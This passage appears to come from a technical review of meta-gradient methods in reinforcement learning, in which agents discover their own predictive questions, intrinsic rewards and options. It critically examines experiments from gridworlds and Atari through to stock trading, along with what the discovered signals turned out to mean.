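Veeriah and colleagues compute the exact derivative over the unroll by working backwards through the updates, which requires a record of each one. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) explain that a simple implementation stores the weights, the optimiser's state and the activations (the intermediate values inside the network) for every update, so memory use grows in proportion to the unroll length.

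If the activations for one update take 10 gigabytes and the weights and optimiser state take 1, storing everything for ten updates would take 110 gigabytes. Checkpointing, a common remedy, stores only the weights and optimiser state for each update and recomputes the activations when needed. This would take 20 gigabytes, 10 for the stored weights and states and 10 for one set of activations, but it requires extra computation.

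Working forwards avoids storing past updates, but the agent must then track how every weight depends on every meta-parameter. This is manageable when the only meta-parameters are a discount and a bootstrapping parameter. An agent with a million weights and a question network with 100,000 would have to track 100 billion derivatives.

Kemaev and colleagues combine the two directions. They work backwards through the sequence of updates, but use a forward calculation for the second derivatives within each update. In tests on language models, this cut the memory needed for activations by about three quarters in 80% of the configurations, and by more than 90% in the best cases. It also cut computing time by up to 25%. The tests did not involve agents learning which questions to ask, but that problem requires derivatives with the same structure. The memory needed for stored weights still grows with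 the length of the unroll.

#### Noise

Longer unrolls also make the meta-gradient noisier. Each update depends on a random batch of experience, so the weights after ten updates depend on ten random batches. In *One Step at a Time*, Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021) measured this in an agent that learned to play Snake while tuning four numbers in its own learning rule, including the discount.

| Unroll length | Final score | Spread of the meta-gradient |
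|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 67 | – |
| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |

The spread is the standard deviation relative to an unroll length of one, and each score is an average over only three runs. The score was much better with three updates than with one, but with ten it was only slightly better than with one.

The longer unrolls may still have given the meta-gradient a better direction. Bonnet and colleagues checked this in a simple prediction problem by averaging 256 estimates of the meta-gradient at every step, which removed most of the noise. Longer unrolls then led to faster learning. But it is rarely practical for an agent to collect hundreds of times as much experience for each change to its meta-parameters.

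As a compromise, they averaged the meta-gradients from several unroll lengths and gave more weight to the shorter ones. With lengths of one, two and three, the weights were about 47%, 32% and 21%. On Snake, this method scored 115, about the same as a plain unroll of three, but reduced the spread from 4.6 to 1.7.

#### Effects the meta-gradient leaves out

Even a long unroll covers only a small part of training, so it misses effects that appear later. It usually also misses how changing the questions within the unroll can change the policy, and therefore the experience the agent collects for its next update. For example, a question might help an agent explore a new room sooner, but the outer update of Veeriah and colleagues treats the experience as fixed, so it gives the question no credit for this.

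Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, study a correction that accounts for the change in experience. They tuned two learning rates for an agent that repeatedly chose between options with unknown rewards. The correction made the learning rates converge to a good setting, which they otherwise moved away from. But it can also make the meta-gradient far noisier, and Vuorio and colleagues knew of no method that used it with a shortened unroll.

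Vuorio and colleagues also tested evolution strategies, which try random changes to the meta-parameters and move towards those that improved performance. The method needs no derivatives through the updates and automatically accounts for changes in experience, but it needs more trials as the number of meta-parameters grows, which is a serious drawback for a question network. In their gridworld test, it learned quickly at first and then got worse. They conclude that every method they tried had severe drawbacks.

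### Learning questions whose answers guide actions

In Veeriah and colleagues' method, a question affects actions only by changing the agent's encoder. In *What Should I Know?*, Kearney, Koop and colleagues (2022) instead had an agent learn questions whose answers it uses as inputs when choosing actions. These answers can help when the current observation leaves out something important, such as how long ago an event happened.

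Their agent has an action-value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. The state s combines the current observation with the answers to the agent's questions. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It then receives a reward r and computes the control error,

δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

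where γ is the main task's discount and s′ is the next state. This is the temporal-difference error from before, but with the best available next action in the target. The agent adjusts the weights ω that define its questions so as to reduce the squared error:

new ω = ω − β ∇ω δ²

After that, the agent updates its answers to the revised questions, and then its action values. It does all of this at every time step, in a single continuing stream of experience, without first unrolling a sequence of updates.

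The control error depends on the question weights through the rest of the agent. An earlier version of the work, by Kearney, Günther and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Useful Predictions by Meta-gradient Descent to Improve Decision-making*, writes this as

∂δ/∂ω = ∂δ/∂w × ∂w/∂ν × ∂ν/∂ω

where w stands for the weights of the action-value function and ν for the weights that produce the answers. The questions shape the answers, the answers shape the action values, and the action values determine the error.

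Each question has one set of weights for its cumulant and, in the first of the two test environments, another for its policy. The cumulant is a weighted sum of the observations, squashed to lie between 0 and 1. If only one input is on and learning raises its weight from −5 to 5, the cumulant rises from about 0.007 to about 0.993. The policy weights set the probability of each action. With two actions, equal weights give each a 50% chance, while weights of 2 and 0 give 88% and 12%. These probabilities are the same in every state, so a question can be about what happens if the agent turns left 88% of the time, but not about what happens if it turns left only when it reaches a wall.

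Neither method learns all three parts of a question. Veeriah and colleagues learn the cumulant and sometimes the discount, but always use the current policy. Kearney and colleagues keep the discount fixed, and their agent learned both the cumulant and the policy in the first environment but only the cumulant in the second. In both of these small environments, agents that learned questions earned more reward than agents that had only the observations.

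The control error is an imperfect guide to which questions are useful, because it measures how wrong the agent's reward predictions are, not how much reward it gets. A robot that sits in a corner, receives no reward and predicts none has a control error of zero, so it has no reason to change its questions. This is less of a problem if the agent explores, because accurate values for all the available actions would show it which ones are better.

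The agent also acts on its answers while the questions are still changing. When a question changes, the old answer may be wrong until the agent relearns it, and the meaning of that input to the action-value function changes too. In the auxiliary-task method, a change of question affects actions only through later updates to the encoder. The 2021 version describes the online method as sensitive to the step sizes for the question weights, which an engineer still has to choose. These step sizes control how quickly each part of a question can change, and the best settings in the paper's test were 0.1 for the cumulant and 0.001 for the policy.

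## Do discovered questions improve learning?

Veeriah and colleagues tested their method in 2019 on two small gridworlds and a set of Atari games. Agents have since become far better at Atari, so the scores are dated, but they still show how the same agent did with and without discovered questions.

The tests included three alternatives to discovery. Two were the hand-written tasks from UNREAL, reward prediction and pixel control. The third was a set of random questions from the same kind of question network, with its weights frozen at their random starting values.

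### When only the answers train the encoder

In this harder test, the policy and value estimate were linear functions of the encoder's output, so they could do little to make up for a poor representation.

In one gridworld, the agent has 40 steps to pick up two objects in four connected rooms. It earns 1 for the first object and 2 for the second, but only if it collects them in the right order. In the other, called Puddleworld, the agent moves around a square in steps whose length varies at random. Agents with discovered questions learned optimal policies in both, while agents with random questions or reward prediction learned notably worse ones.

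Reward prediction's poor result here is unsurprising, because the next reward is zero almost everywhere except beside an object. An encoder that learns only to predict that reward can do well without learning to distinguish one distant room from another.

For Atari, Veeriah and colleagues used IMPALA, a 2018 agent that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once (here, 200). With discovered questions, the agent reached scores comparable to those of an ordinary IMPALA agent after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at normal speed. All three alternatives scored far lower, and the hand-written tasks produced almost no learning. The agent with discovered questions clearly beat ordinary IMPALA in Gravitar and Frostbite, two of the six games reported.

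However, an agent that relied on discovered questions learned more slowly than one whose main task trained the encoder directly, in both the gridworlds and Atari. The Gravitar and Frostbite results may be partly due to longer training, because the comparison is with IMPALA's score at 200 million frames.

The comparison with the alternatives is also somewhat uneven. The main-task loss adjusts the discovered questions throughout training but does not affect random questions or pixel control. UNREAL's tasks were meant to supplement the main task's training of the encoder, but in this test they replaced it.

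In the gridworlds, the agent did worse with too few or too many questions, just as it did with too short or too long an unroll. Two questions were too few for it to learn a good policy. All the larger numbers that Veeriah and colleagues tried were enough, but the agent learned more slowly with 128. They did not tune the number of questions or the unroll length for the other experiments, so the Atari results might have been better with other values.

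Each of these results is an average of three runs, which is few for reinforcement learning, where two runs of the same agent can end with quite different scores.

### When the main task trains the encoder too

Veeriah and colleagues tested the more usual arrangement, in which the main task also trains the encoder, on 57 Atari games. They compared plain IMPALA with three versions that each added one auxiliary task, which was discovered questions, reward prediction or pixel control. To speed up discovery, they gave the question network the encoder's output so it didn't have to learn its own representation from raw images. They tuned each auxiliary task's settings on ten of the games and used the same settings for all 57.

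No auxiliary task beat plain IMPALA on every game. Veeriah and colleagues ranked all 57 games by how much pixel control improved on IMPALA, to find those where auxiliary tasks were most useful. On the top ten, discovered questions gave large gains over IMPALA in six games, small gains in two and losses in two. Their median score across these ten games was also higher than pixel control's. Over wider sets of games, Veeriah and colleagues claim only that discovered questions are competitive with hand-written ones. Reward prediction made little difference either way.

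Ranking the games like this favours pixel control, so it is impressive that discovered questions did better. But the ranking probably exaggerates their gains over plain IMPALA. With three runs per game, some games will rank high partly because IMPALA's runs were unlucky, and almost any other agent would look good against those runs. A fairer test would use one set of IMPALA runs to choose the games and a new set to measure the gains.

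The experiment also included no agent with random questions, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from discovering good questions and how much from having 128 extra things to predict.

### A longer route to the same loss?

The first version of the paper had only the harder test, which led one reviewer to suspect that the method might simply minimise the main-task loss indirectly, according to the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper. In that test, the main task can't adjust the encoder directly, but it can adjust the questions, which in turn adjust the encoder. If the reviewer was right, the encoder would learn nothing from the questions that it couldn't have learned from the main task.

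The one-weight example works the same way, because the main task could have moved the weight to 3 directly. So the harder test shows that meta-gradients can use questions to train the encoder for the main task, which is an achievement in a large network, but it doesn't show that the questions add anything.

The reviewer pointed out that if this suspicion were right, no agent with discovered questions should beat the ordinary agent, and none did in the originally submitted experiments. Another reviewer made a similar complaint and found it striking that the ordinary agent did better throughout.

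Veeriah and colleagues responded with the first joint-training results. All three reviewers raised their scores, but they still wanted more runs, and two asked for a wider range of environments. The final paper partly met these requests, with 57 games and three runs of each agent.

The joint-training results count against the strong form of the objection. The main task was already training the encoder directly, so if the questions were only an indirect way of doing the same thing, they should not have produced large gains in six games.

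The outer loop measures the main-task loss after several updates on new experience, which ordinary training doesn't do. The discovered questions might therefore help the agent minimise the same loss more effectively, much as a better step size would, without teaching the encoder anything new about the game. But the question network also receives future observations, so its questions could carry information about what happens next that the rewards leave out. Training a second agent whose question network receives only present observations could help separate these explanations. If the gains were just as large, information about the future would not explain them.

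Another test is to freeze the discovered questions and train a new agent on them from scratch. The questions should help the new agent if they capture something lasting about the game, but might not if they mostly corrected the first agent's encoder at a particular moment. Rafiee and colleagues ran this kind of test on their generate-and-test method and found that the surviving questions helped new agents. Veeriah and colleagues did not report such a test.

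The closest result for meta-gradients comes from *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* (2021), which is about behaviours instead of predictions. An option is a behaviour with its own reward and stopping rule. The reward roughly corresponds to a cumulant and the stopping rule to a discount. Meta-gradients learned both across a set of training tasks. A top-level policy starting from random weights then learned new tasks faster when it could use these options. So meta-gradients can find signals that remain useful to a different learner. But these options came from training on many tasks, which favours general options, whereas Veeriah and colleagues' questions only had to help with one game.

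### Random questions do well after all

Random questions did badly in the 2019 tests but did well in a later paper with several of the same authors. *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2021) used far more random questions and made them more varied.

They divided each Atari image into 16 patches and computed one random weighted sum of the pixels in each. The basic signals were the changes in these 16 numbers from one step to the next. Most questions were about what would happen to some of these signals if the agent took a particular random sequence of up to eight actions. A game with 18 actions had 2,320 questions, none chosen for its meaning.

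Random questions matched or substantially beat three hand-designed auxiliary tasks, including pixel control, on 49 Atari games when both the main task and the answers trained the encoder. When only the answers trained the encoder, the agent still beat an ordinary agent of the same type (A2C, an older and simpler design than IMPALA). It matched the ordinary agent's final performance on 12 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments. These results are averages over five runs.

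Zheng and colleagues used a small empty room to show why questions about specific actions can help. The agent learned the value of each position under a policy of moving at random, and its only signal was whether it had just bumped into a wall. When the question was how often it would bump into walls under that policy, positions on opposite sides of the room had the same answer, so the encoder was not trained to tell them apart, although one was closer to the reward. When the questions were whether the agent would bump into a wall after moving up, down, left or right, the encoder had to separate these positions. With questions about sequences of three moves, the value estimates became as accurate as those of an agent trained directly on the reward.

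Veeriah and colleagues' method can't produce questions about specific actions, because all its questions assume the agent follows its current policy. It can partly make up for this by learning a cumulant that, unlike a bump sensor's reading, differs between the two sides of the room.

The number of questions probably matters too. In six Atari games, Zheng and colleagues compared their action-based questions with an equal number of random questions that assumed the current policy. The action-based questions did better in three games, about the same in two and worse in one. This suggests that the 128 random questions from 2019 may have failed partly because there were too few, though the signals and the underlying agent also differed between the two papers.

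*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) also reports strong performance from questions with random cumulants, in Atari games where rewards are rare. But in Rafiee and colleagues' small environments, with only five or eight auxiliary tasks, generate-and-test did better than a fixed random set. Choosing questions carefully may matter most when the agent can handle only a few.

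This weakens the case for discovery because random questions need much less computation and tuning. They don't need an outer loop, a record of past updates or a second step size. Rafiee and colleagues also describe meta-learning methods as needing a lot of training data and being notoriously hard to tune. Discovered questions would have to do clearly better than a large random set to justify the extra work, and neither paper compares the two directly. Zheng and colleagues leave the adaptation of their questions during training to future work.

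### Trading shares

Later researchers have extended the method more often than they have repeated the original experiments. For example, *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (2023) gives the agent the answers as inputs. The most detailed recent test of the original design is in the stock-trading paper that Orra and colleagues published in August 2026.

Orra and colleagues built their trading agent on PPO, a standard method for training policies. The agent trades 30 stocks in each of four markets. They trained it on daily prices from 2010 to 2023 and tested it on prices from January 2024 to March 2025. They compared it with plain PPO, several other trading agents and some simple strategies, such as buying stocks and holding them. Three of the competing agents had hand-written auxiliary tasks, such as predicting market volatility.

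| Market | Discovered questions | Plain PPO | Best other method | Market index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US (Dow Jones) | 21.8% | 15.7% | 18.2% | 8.2% |
| UK (FTSE 100) | 19.2% | 13.0% | 14.3% | 9.8% |
| India (Sensex) | 16.7% | 11.9% | 15.1% | 6.7% |
| Taiwan (TAIEX) | 30.3% | 21.5% | 26.8% | 17.6% |

These are annual returns, and those for the learning agents are averages over five runs. The agent with discovered questions had the highest return in all four markets, and also the highest return relative to volatility, though only narrowly in the US (1.46 against 1.42). In three of the markets, the second-highest return came from an agent with a hand-written auxiliary task. The standard deviation between runs was 1 to 2 percentage points, so the lead in returns over plain PPO is large by comparison, but the lead over the best competitor in India is not.

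The four markets are weaker evidence than four separate experiments, because they cover the same 15 months and stock prices around the world tend to move together. The simulation assumes that the agent can always trade at the closing price without affecting it. This makes the returns a poor guide to real profits, but the same assumption applies to every agent in the comparison.

The results depended heavily on the number of questions and the unroll length, as they had in the gridworlds. On US shares, the total return over the test period was about 15% with 2 questions, 26% with 16, 27–28% with 64 and 21% with 128. It was 14% with an unroll length of one, 28% with 20 and 23% with 50. Plain PPO earned 19.7%, so the agent did worse with 2 questions or an unroll length of one than with no questions. Orra and colleagues measured these returns on the test period itself, so the results don't show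 whether a trader could have picked good settings in advance.

Encouragingly, a different group got gains in a very different domain, and the settings that worked best were similar to those in the gridworlds. But Orra and colleagues did not test random questions either. They attribute the gains to the discovered questions, and the comparison with plain PPO supports this only because the questions were the main thing added. A large set of random predictions about share prices might have helped as much.

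No one seems to have repeated the 57-game comparison independently. As of late 2026, there is fairly good evidence that an agent with discovered questions can outperform the same agent without them, at least with suitable settings, but much less evidence that the improvement comes from the discovery itself.

Orra and colleagues also did not examine what their agent's questions were about. They suggest the questions provide useful information about the market at several time scales, but they don't report any of the learned cumulants or discounts. They plot the agent's trades, which switch direction less often than plain PPO's, but this describes the policy rather than the questions.

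Better performance alone can't fill this gap, because a prediction task can help even when the predictions contain almost no information. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested DiscoRL, a learning rule produced by meta-learning, on tasks where several agents learn together. One of the rule's auxiliary predictions became almost uniform, giving nearly equal probability to every outcome. Yet when the researchers removed the loss that trained this prediction, the policy collapsed early in training.

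## What did discovered questions turn out to ask in small environments?

Veeriah and colleagues (2019) did not say what any of their 128 questions were about. They did not report the cumulants or discounts that the question network produced for Atari or the gridworlds. The conference's summary of the paper's reviews contains no request for this information.

The paper therefore shows that the discovered questions were useful, but it reports no attempt to read one, so it is not evidence that people can't read them. The gridworlds would have been a good place to start. In Puddleworld, the agent observes only its position in a square, so if the question network looked only one step ahead, the researchers could have drawn each cumulant as a coloured map.

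Someone who does look at a discovered question could find any of the following:

- a nameable quantity that an expert would have suggested, such as the time until the next collision
- a nameable quantity that no expert had suggested
- nothing that a person can state in ordinary terms.

Researchers can check a proposed name for a discovered question by writing the named question by hand and training a new agent with it. If the name is right, the new agent should do about as well as the original. Showing that a question has no name is harder, because a more patient reader might find one.

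### Monsoon World

In their 2022 work on questions whose answers guide actions, Kearney and colleagues looked at what their agent had learned to predict. They chose their first environment, Monsoon World, partly because it is simple enough to make this possible.

The agent tends a field and chooses at each step whether to water the crops. During a drought the crops grow only if the agent waters them, and during a monsoon only if it doesn't. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the crops grow and 0 when they don't. The seasons follow a four-step cycle, with two steps of drought and two of monsoon, whatever the agent does.

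The agent sees only whether the crops grew, not which season it is. Growth could mean that it watered them in a drought or left them alone in a monsoon. An agent with only this observation earned about 0.5 per step, no better than tossing a coin.

An expert could solve the problem with two predictive questions, "how long until watering produces growth?" and "how long until not watering produces growth?" In both, the cumulant is 1 when the crops grow and 0 otherwise, and the discount is 0.9 until they grow and 0 when they do. They have the same form as the question about the robot and the wall, with growth in place of impact. They differ only in their policies, which are always to water for the first question and never to water for the second.

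Answering these questions takes some memory, because a single observation doesn't reveal the season. In the thesis version of Kearney's algorithm, each answer depends on the previous step's answers as well as the new observation, so information can carry over between steps.

Kearney and colleagues gave their agent two questions with adjustable cumulants and policies. Both policies started with an equal chance of watering and not watering. After about a million steps, the agent had solved the task in 29 of 30 runs, and it performed about as well as a comparison agent with expert help. (The accounts differ on what this help was. In the 2021 version, Kearney and colleagues describe an agent that learned the answers to the two expert questions, while the main text of the 2022 paper describes one that received the season directly.)

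The 2021 version reported that the agent succeeded but didn't describe its questions. In 2022, the researchers also plotted the weights that defined the questions. The successful runs fell into a few types, with two kinds of cumulant and policy for each of the two questions. One learned policy was to almost never water, which matches an expert question. Another was to water at random about 20% of the time, which matches neither expert question. Kearney adds that the answers to the learned questions could resemble the answers to the expert questions even when the cumulants and policies were quite different.

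The table shows how much the unexpected policy matters by itself. It gives the correct answers for three policies, all with the experts' cumulant and discount, assuming two monsoon steps follow two drought steps.

| Current step | Always water | Never water | Water 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drought step | 1 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Second drought step | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| First monsoon step | 0.81 | 1 | 0.97 |
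| Second monsoon step | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 |

A question about watering 20% of the time has lower answers in a drought and higher answers in a monsoon, as does a question about never watering. Its answers also distinguish the two monsoon steps, which the answers for never watering cannot do. Different questions can have similar answers here because growth under any fixed policy follows the same four-step cycle.

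The exact figure of 20% may not mean much. The step size for the policy weights was a hundred times smaller than for the cumulant weights, and a penalty on large weights pulled the policies back towards 50%. A policy that was moving from 50% towards never watering could have stopped on the way. Also, any one column of the table is enough to choose the right action at every step, so once one of the agent's questions worked well, the control error may have done little to change the other.

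In the one run that failed, the agent earned about 0.5 per step, the same as an agent with no predictions. Its cumulants and policies did not fit the types from the successful runs, and its answers did not follow the cycle of the seasons. Kearney and colleagues conclude that not every prediction is useful. This is plausible, but a single failure is weak evidence for it, because something else could have caused both the failure and the odd questions. Training agents with random, frozen questions would have been a better test.

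Kearney and colleagues say the learned cumulants and policies "make sense" when compared with the experts' choices. But they had an advantage in interpreting them, because they already knew two questions that solved the problem and could look for similarities. They also describe the expert questions in words but only plot the learned cumulants.

The agent in Monsoon World could hardly have learned an unreadable question. It observes only whether the crops grew, so a cumulant can take just two values, one for growth and one for no growth. The policy is a single probability of watering. With the discount fixed, these three numbers describe any question the agent could learn, and a person can always put them into words. For example, the question with the unexpected policy might be "how soon will the crops grow if the agent waters one time in five?"

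### Frost Hollow

The second environment, Frost Hollow, gave the agent more to choose from. *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (Butcher, 2022) introduced it to study how one agent's predictions can guide another agent's decisions. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (2022) extends it to a virtual-reality version in which a person interacts with the predicting agent, so it helps if people can understand the predictions.

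In Kearney and colleagues' version, the agent walks along a line of seven positions, with a fire in the middle and a shelter at each end. The agent gains a unit of heat for each step it spends by the fire, and it earns a reward of 1 when it has collected enough. Every eight steps, a cold wind blows for two steps and takes away all of the agent's heat unless the agent is in a shelter. The agent observes its position, its heat and whether the wind is blowing. It doesn't observe the time since the last gust, and if it waits until it feels the wind, it is too late to reach a shelter.

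The expert question, from Butcher's work, is about the coming wind. Its cumulant is the wind signal, its discount is 0.9 and its policy is the agent's current behaviour. Kearney and colleagues gave their agent one question with the same discount and policy, and let it learn the cumulant. The learned cumulant was a weighted sum of nine inputs: seven for the agent's position, one for its heat and one for the wind. The weights started out random.

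In successful runs, most of the weight ended up on heat, so the agent's question was roughly "how much heat will the agent have over the next ten steps or so, if it keeps behaving as it does now?" A person can put this question into words, but it is not what the experts had chosen.

Kearney and colleagues think this makes sense because heat leads directly to reward and also carries information about the wind. An agent in the open should expect to lose its heat when the wind comes. Suppose the agent has 5 units of heat, collects no more and stays in the open. Three steps before a gust, the answer is 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5, because the agent will still have its heat for two more steps. The answer falls to 5 two steps before the gust and to 0 one step before, so the drop can warn the agent that a gust is coming.

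This explanation works better for an agent that still gets caught by the wind than for one that has learned to avoid it. The answer to the question depends on the agent's current behaviour, so once the agent reliably takes shelter, it no longer expects to lose its heat and the warning should fade. The expert question doesn't have this problem, because the wind blows on the same schedule whatever the agent does.

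#### Did the heat question work better?

The researchers compared three agents over the last 1,000 steps of training, with 30 runs each. The maximum score was 50.

| Agent | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned question | 18.7 | 4.2 |
| No question | 7 | 2.9 |
| Expert question | 3.3 | 1.6 |

The agent with the learned question did best, and its lead over the agent with no question was a little more than twice the standard error of the difference. The agent with the expert question appeared to do worse than the agent with no question, but that gap is small enough to be chance.

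Individual runs varied widely around these averages. A standard error of 4.2 over 30 runs implies a standard deviation of about 23. Scores between 0 and 50 with an average of 18.7 can't have a standard deviation much above 24, so most runs must have scored close to 0 or close to 50. If every run had scored exactly 0 or 50, about 11 of the 30 agents with a learned question would have mastered the task, compared with about 4 of the 30 with no question. The learned question seems to have made success more likely, but most agents with one probably still failed.

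The published details of the experiment conflict. The main text gives the training length as 249,000 steps, but an appendix gives 2,499,000. The text also says that earning a reward takes at least 50 steps, which would limit the score to 20 instead of 50. With a limit of 20, the scores could not have varied as much as they did, so the limit was probably 50. Kearney's thesis gives the heat needed for a reward as 12 units in the text and 6 in a caption. These conflicts don't change the ranking of the three agents, but the training length affects how to read the expert question's poor result, because an agent that failed after 249,000 steps might have succeeded with ten times as many.

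The expert question had done much better in Butcher's earlier experiments, where, according to Kearney and colleagues, many of the agents with hand-selected predictions scored about 30 and the best scored about 40. Those agents stored their values in a table, whereas the newer ones used a neural network. Kearney and colleagues conclude that a question's usefulness depends on how the agent represents its situation and learns, as well as on the environment. The abstract of their published paper describes the discovered questions as similar to or better than expert ones in both environments. This is accurate for the agents they trained, but in Frost Hollow the discovered questions beat an expert question that was working unusually badly.

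It is also unclear how much the emphasis on heat reflects its usefulness. When a cumulant is a weighted sum, changing a weight has an effect proportional to the input it multiplies. Heat can reach at least 6, while the other eight inputs are always 0 or 1. If the agent received heat as a plain count, the heat weight would tend to change faster than the others, even if heat were no more useful to predict. Success might also have increased the heat weight, rather than the heat weight leading to success. An agent that keeps getting caught in the wind rarely has much heat, so its heat weight tends to change little.

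Training agents with a hand-written heat question would help settle this, but Kearney and colleagues do not report such a test. If these agents did as well as those that learned their question, "future heat" would be a good name for the learned question. If they did worse, the smaller weights on position and wind might matter, or the learning agents might have benefited from different questions at different stages of training.

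### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

Researchers have also used meta-gradients to learn intrinsic rewards, and have examined some of these more closely. An intrinsic reward is a signal that an agent learns from in place of, or as well as, the reward for its task. As with a cumulant, the agent cares about the signal's future sum, but it chooses actions to make that sum large instead of only predicting it.

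Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, learned intrinsic rewards over many simulated lifetimes. In each lifetime, a new agent started with a random policy and trained for hundreds of episodes on the intrinsic reward alone. An outer loop adjusted the intrinsic reward to increase the total task reward agents collected per lifetime. The network that produced the intrinsic reward received the agent's entire history, so the same move could receive a different reward early and late in a lifetime.

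The researchers then looked at which behaviour the learned signal rewarded in four gridworlds.

| Gridworld | What an agent could not know at birth | What the learned signal encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Where the invisible goal is | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then going straight to it |
| Random ABC | Whether object A or C is worth more (B is never worth collecting) | Trying A and C in turn, then returning to the better one, and avoiding B throughout |
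| Key-Box | Which of three boxes is best, and that all of them need a key | Fetching the key first, although it earns nothing itself |
| Non-stationary ABC | That A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Relying less on the better object shortly before each swap |

In one Random ABC lifetime, A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. The intrinsic reward favoured A in the first episode. In the second, it favoured C if the agent had already tried A, and A if the agent had already tried C. By the third episode, when the agent had tried both, the reward favoured A.

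People can name exploring the rooms, comparing the objects and fetching the key, and the researchers expected to find these behaviours. They had designed each gridworld around a sensible strategy, and for Random ABC they stated in advance what a good intrinsic reward should learn. This makes the signals easier to recognise, so the experiments were not a hard test of whether people can read a signal without knowing what to look for.

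The behaviour before a swap can be put into words, but it is more surprising. A few episodes before A and C changed values, the intrinsic reward became negative even though the agent was correctly collecting the best object. This made its policy more random, so it adapted faster when the swap came. Someone who examined only those episodes might conclude that the reward was faulty. It makes sense only to someone who knows that the swaps happen on a regular schedule.

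Zheng and colleagues also gave the Random ABC reward signal to agents unlike those that had shaped it. Some had reversed controls, some could also move diagonally, and some used a different learning algorithm. The signal still helped them learn, which supports the idea that it was about the objects in the gridworld rather than the quirks of one kind of agent. Questions that a single agent discovers during a single run don't have to work for other agents, so they may be harder to read than these rewards.

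### Subgoals with and without a clear destination

In *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals*, options learned on training tasks helped on new ones. The researchers also plotted what the options did in a gridworld of four connected rooms, where the training goals were all in three of the rooms. They drew arrows showing which way each option would move the agent from every position, and marked where the arrows led.

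When the agent had four options, three each led to a different room containing goals. The researchers say these three made intuitive sense given the training tasks. The fourth led to one of two rooms, depending on where the agent started, so it added little to the others. By the end of training, the agent used only three of the four options frequently.

The results were less clear-cut when the researchers changed the number of options. With two options, one led to the upper-left room and the other covered both remaining rooms. With eight, five led to rooms that contained goals and two mostly moved the agent left. The researchers could not identify a well-defined subgoal for the last. They suggest that the five options leading to rooms had clearer destinations because the agent chose them more often during training.

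The option with no clear subgoal is the closest example in these small environments of a discovered signal without a name. But it may lack a name because it never learned to do anything in particular, not because it has a precise purpose that people can't express. If so, it tells us little about whether useful signals can be unreadable. It does suggest that some of what an agent discovers may be left over from training, particularly when the agent has more signals than it needs. The same could be true of some of Veeriah and colleagues' 128 questions, although their agent trained on all of them continuously and never chose among them.

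The drawings also show the behaviour that each option learned, not the reward that produced it. Many different rewards could lead an agent to the same room, so even when a person can say that an option "goes to the upper-left room", the reward formula that the meta-gradient learned might still be hard to describe.

### Environments too large to draw

The same researchers had an agent learn five options in the first-person mazes of DeepMind Lab. They could not draw an arrow for every position there, so they drew sample paths on a map of the maze. The paths showed that the options explored in different ways, and that one headed straight for the goal once it came into view. *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* describes these options as diverse and useful for exploration, but it identifies a destination for each option only in the gridworld.

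*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) had already encountered a similar difficulty with Atari games. To check whether the learned reward simply favoured certain actions or also depended on what was happening in the game, the researchers ran a trained agent in each game for 100,000 steps without further learning. They then calculated the average and spread of the intrinsic reward for each action. For most actions the reward varied a lot, so it did depend on the situation, but these statistics can't show which features of the game affected it.

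## What do the predictions discovered at large scale contain?

Veeriah and colleagues' agent learned its own cumulants and discounts, but each of its predictions was still an estimate of a discounted sum. Anyone with a copy of the question network could compute the cumulants and know exactly what the agent was predicting, even if it was hard to put into words. In larger experiments, researchers have used meta-gradients to learn the whole target that a prediction is trained towards, so there may be no cumulant to inspect.

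In 2020, Xu and colleagues partly automated the choice of what an agent predicts by using a network to produce its learning target. The agent still learned one value per state, so people had already decided what kind of thing it should predict.

### Learned Policy Gradient

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) removed that decision too. For each state, its agents output a policy and a list, y, of 30 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Nothing in the design specifies what these numbers mean. A separate network, called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) and shared by many agents, learns how to update both outputs.

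LPG reads a stretch of an agent's experience backwards, from the last step to the first, so the target for a state can depend on what happened afterwards. At each step it receives the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount, the probability that the agent gave to the action it took, and the agent's y for the current and next states. It outputs a number, π̂, and a target list, ŷ. The agent then changes its weights θ in the direction

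π̂ ∇θ log π(a|s) − k ∇θ D(y(s), ŷ)

averaged over its experience. The first term makes action a more likely if π̂ is positive and less likely if π̂ is negative. The second term moves y towards its target. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and k sets how strongly the agent trains y.

At the start of discovery, LPG's weights are random and y is meaningless. The agent never uses y to choose actions, so y can help only if LPG learns both to set informative targets for it and to use the resulting predictions when computing π̂. Meta-gradients have to train both abilities together by adjusting LPG to increase the reward that agents earn after several updates. Oh and colleagues found this training very unstable without extra penalty terms. They trained LPG on 15 small environments, mostly gridworlds with objects to collect. The rest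 were chains of states in which the first action decides a reward at the end.

### Did LPG rediscover the value function?

To see what y contained, Oh and colleagues fixed an agent's policy in a new gridworld and let LPG update only y. Some of y's 30 numbers became large first near rewarding objects and then at neighbouring positions, much as true values would.

They also trained a small neural network, called a probe, to compute a state's true value from its y. On ten gridworlds it had not seen, the probe recovered values at the agents' discount of 0.995 almost as accurately as a probe given an ordinary value function. It also recovered values for shorter horizons, down to a discount of 0.9, which the probe given only the ordinary value could not do well.

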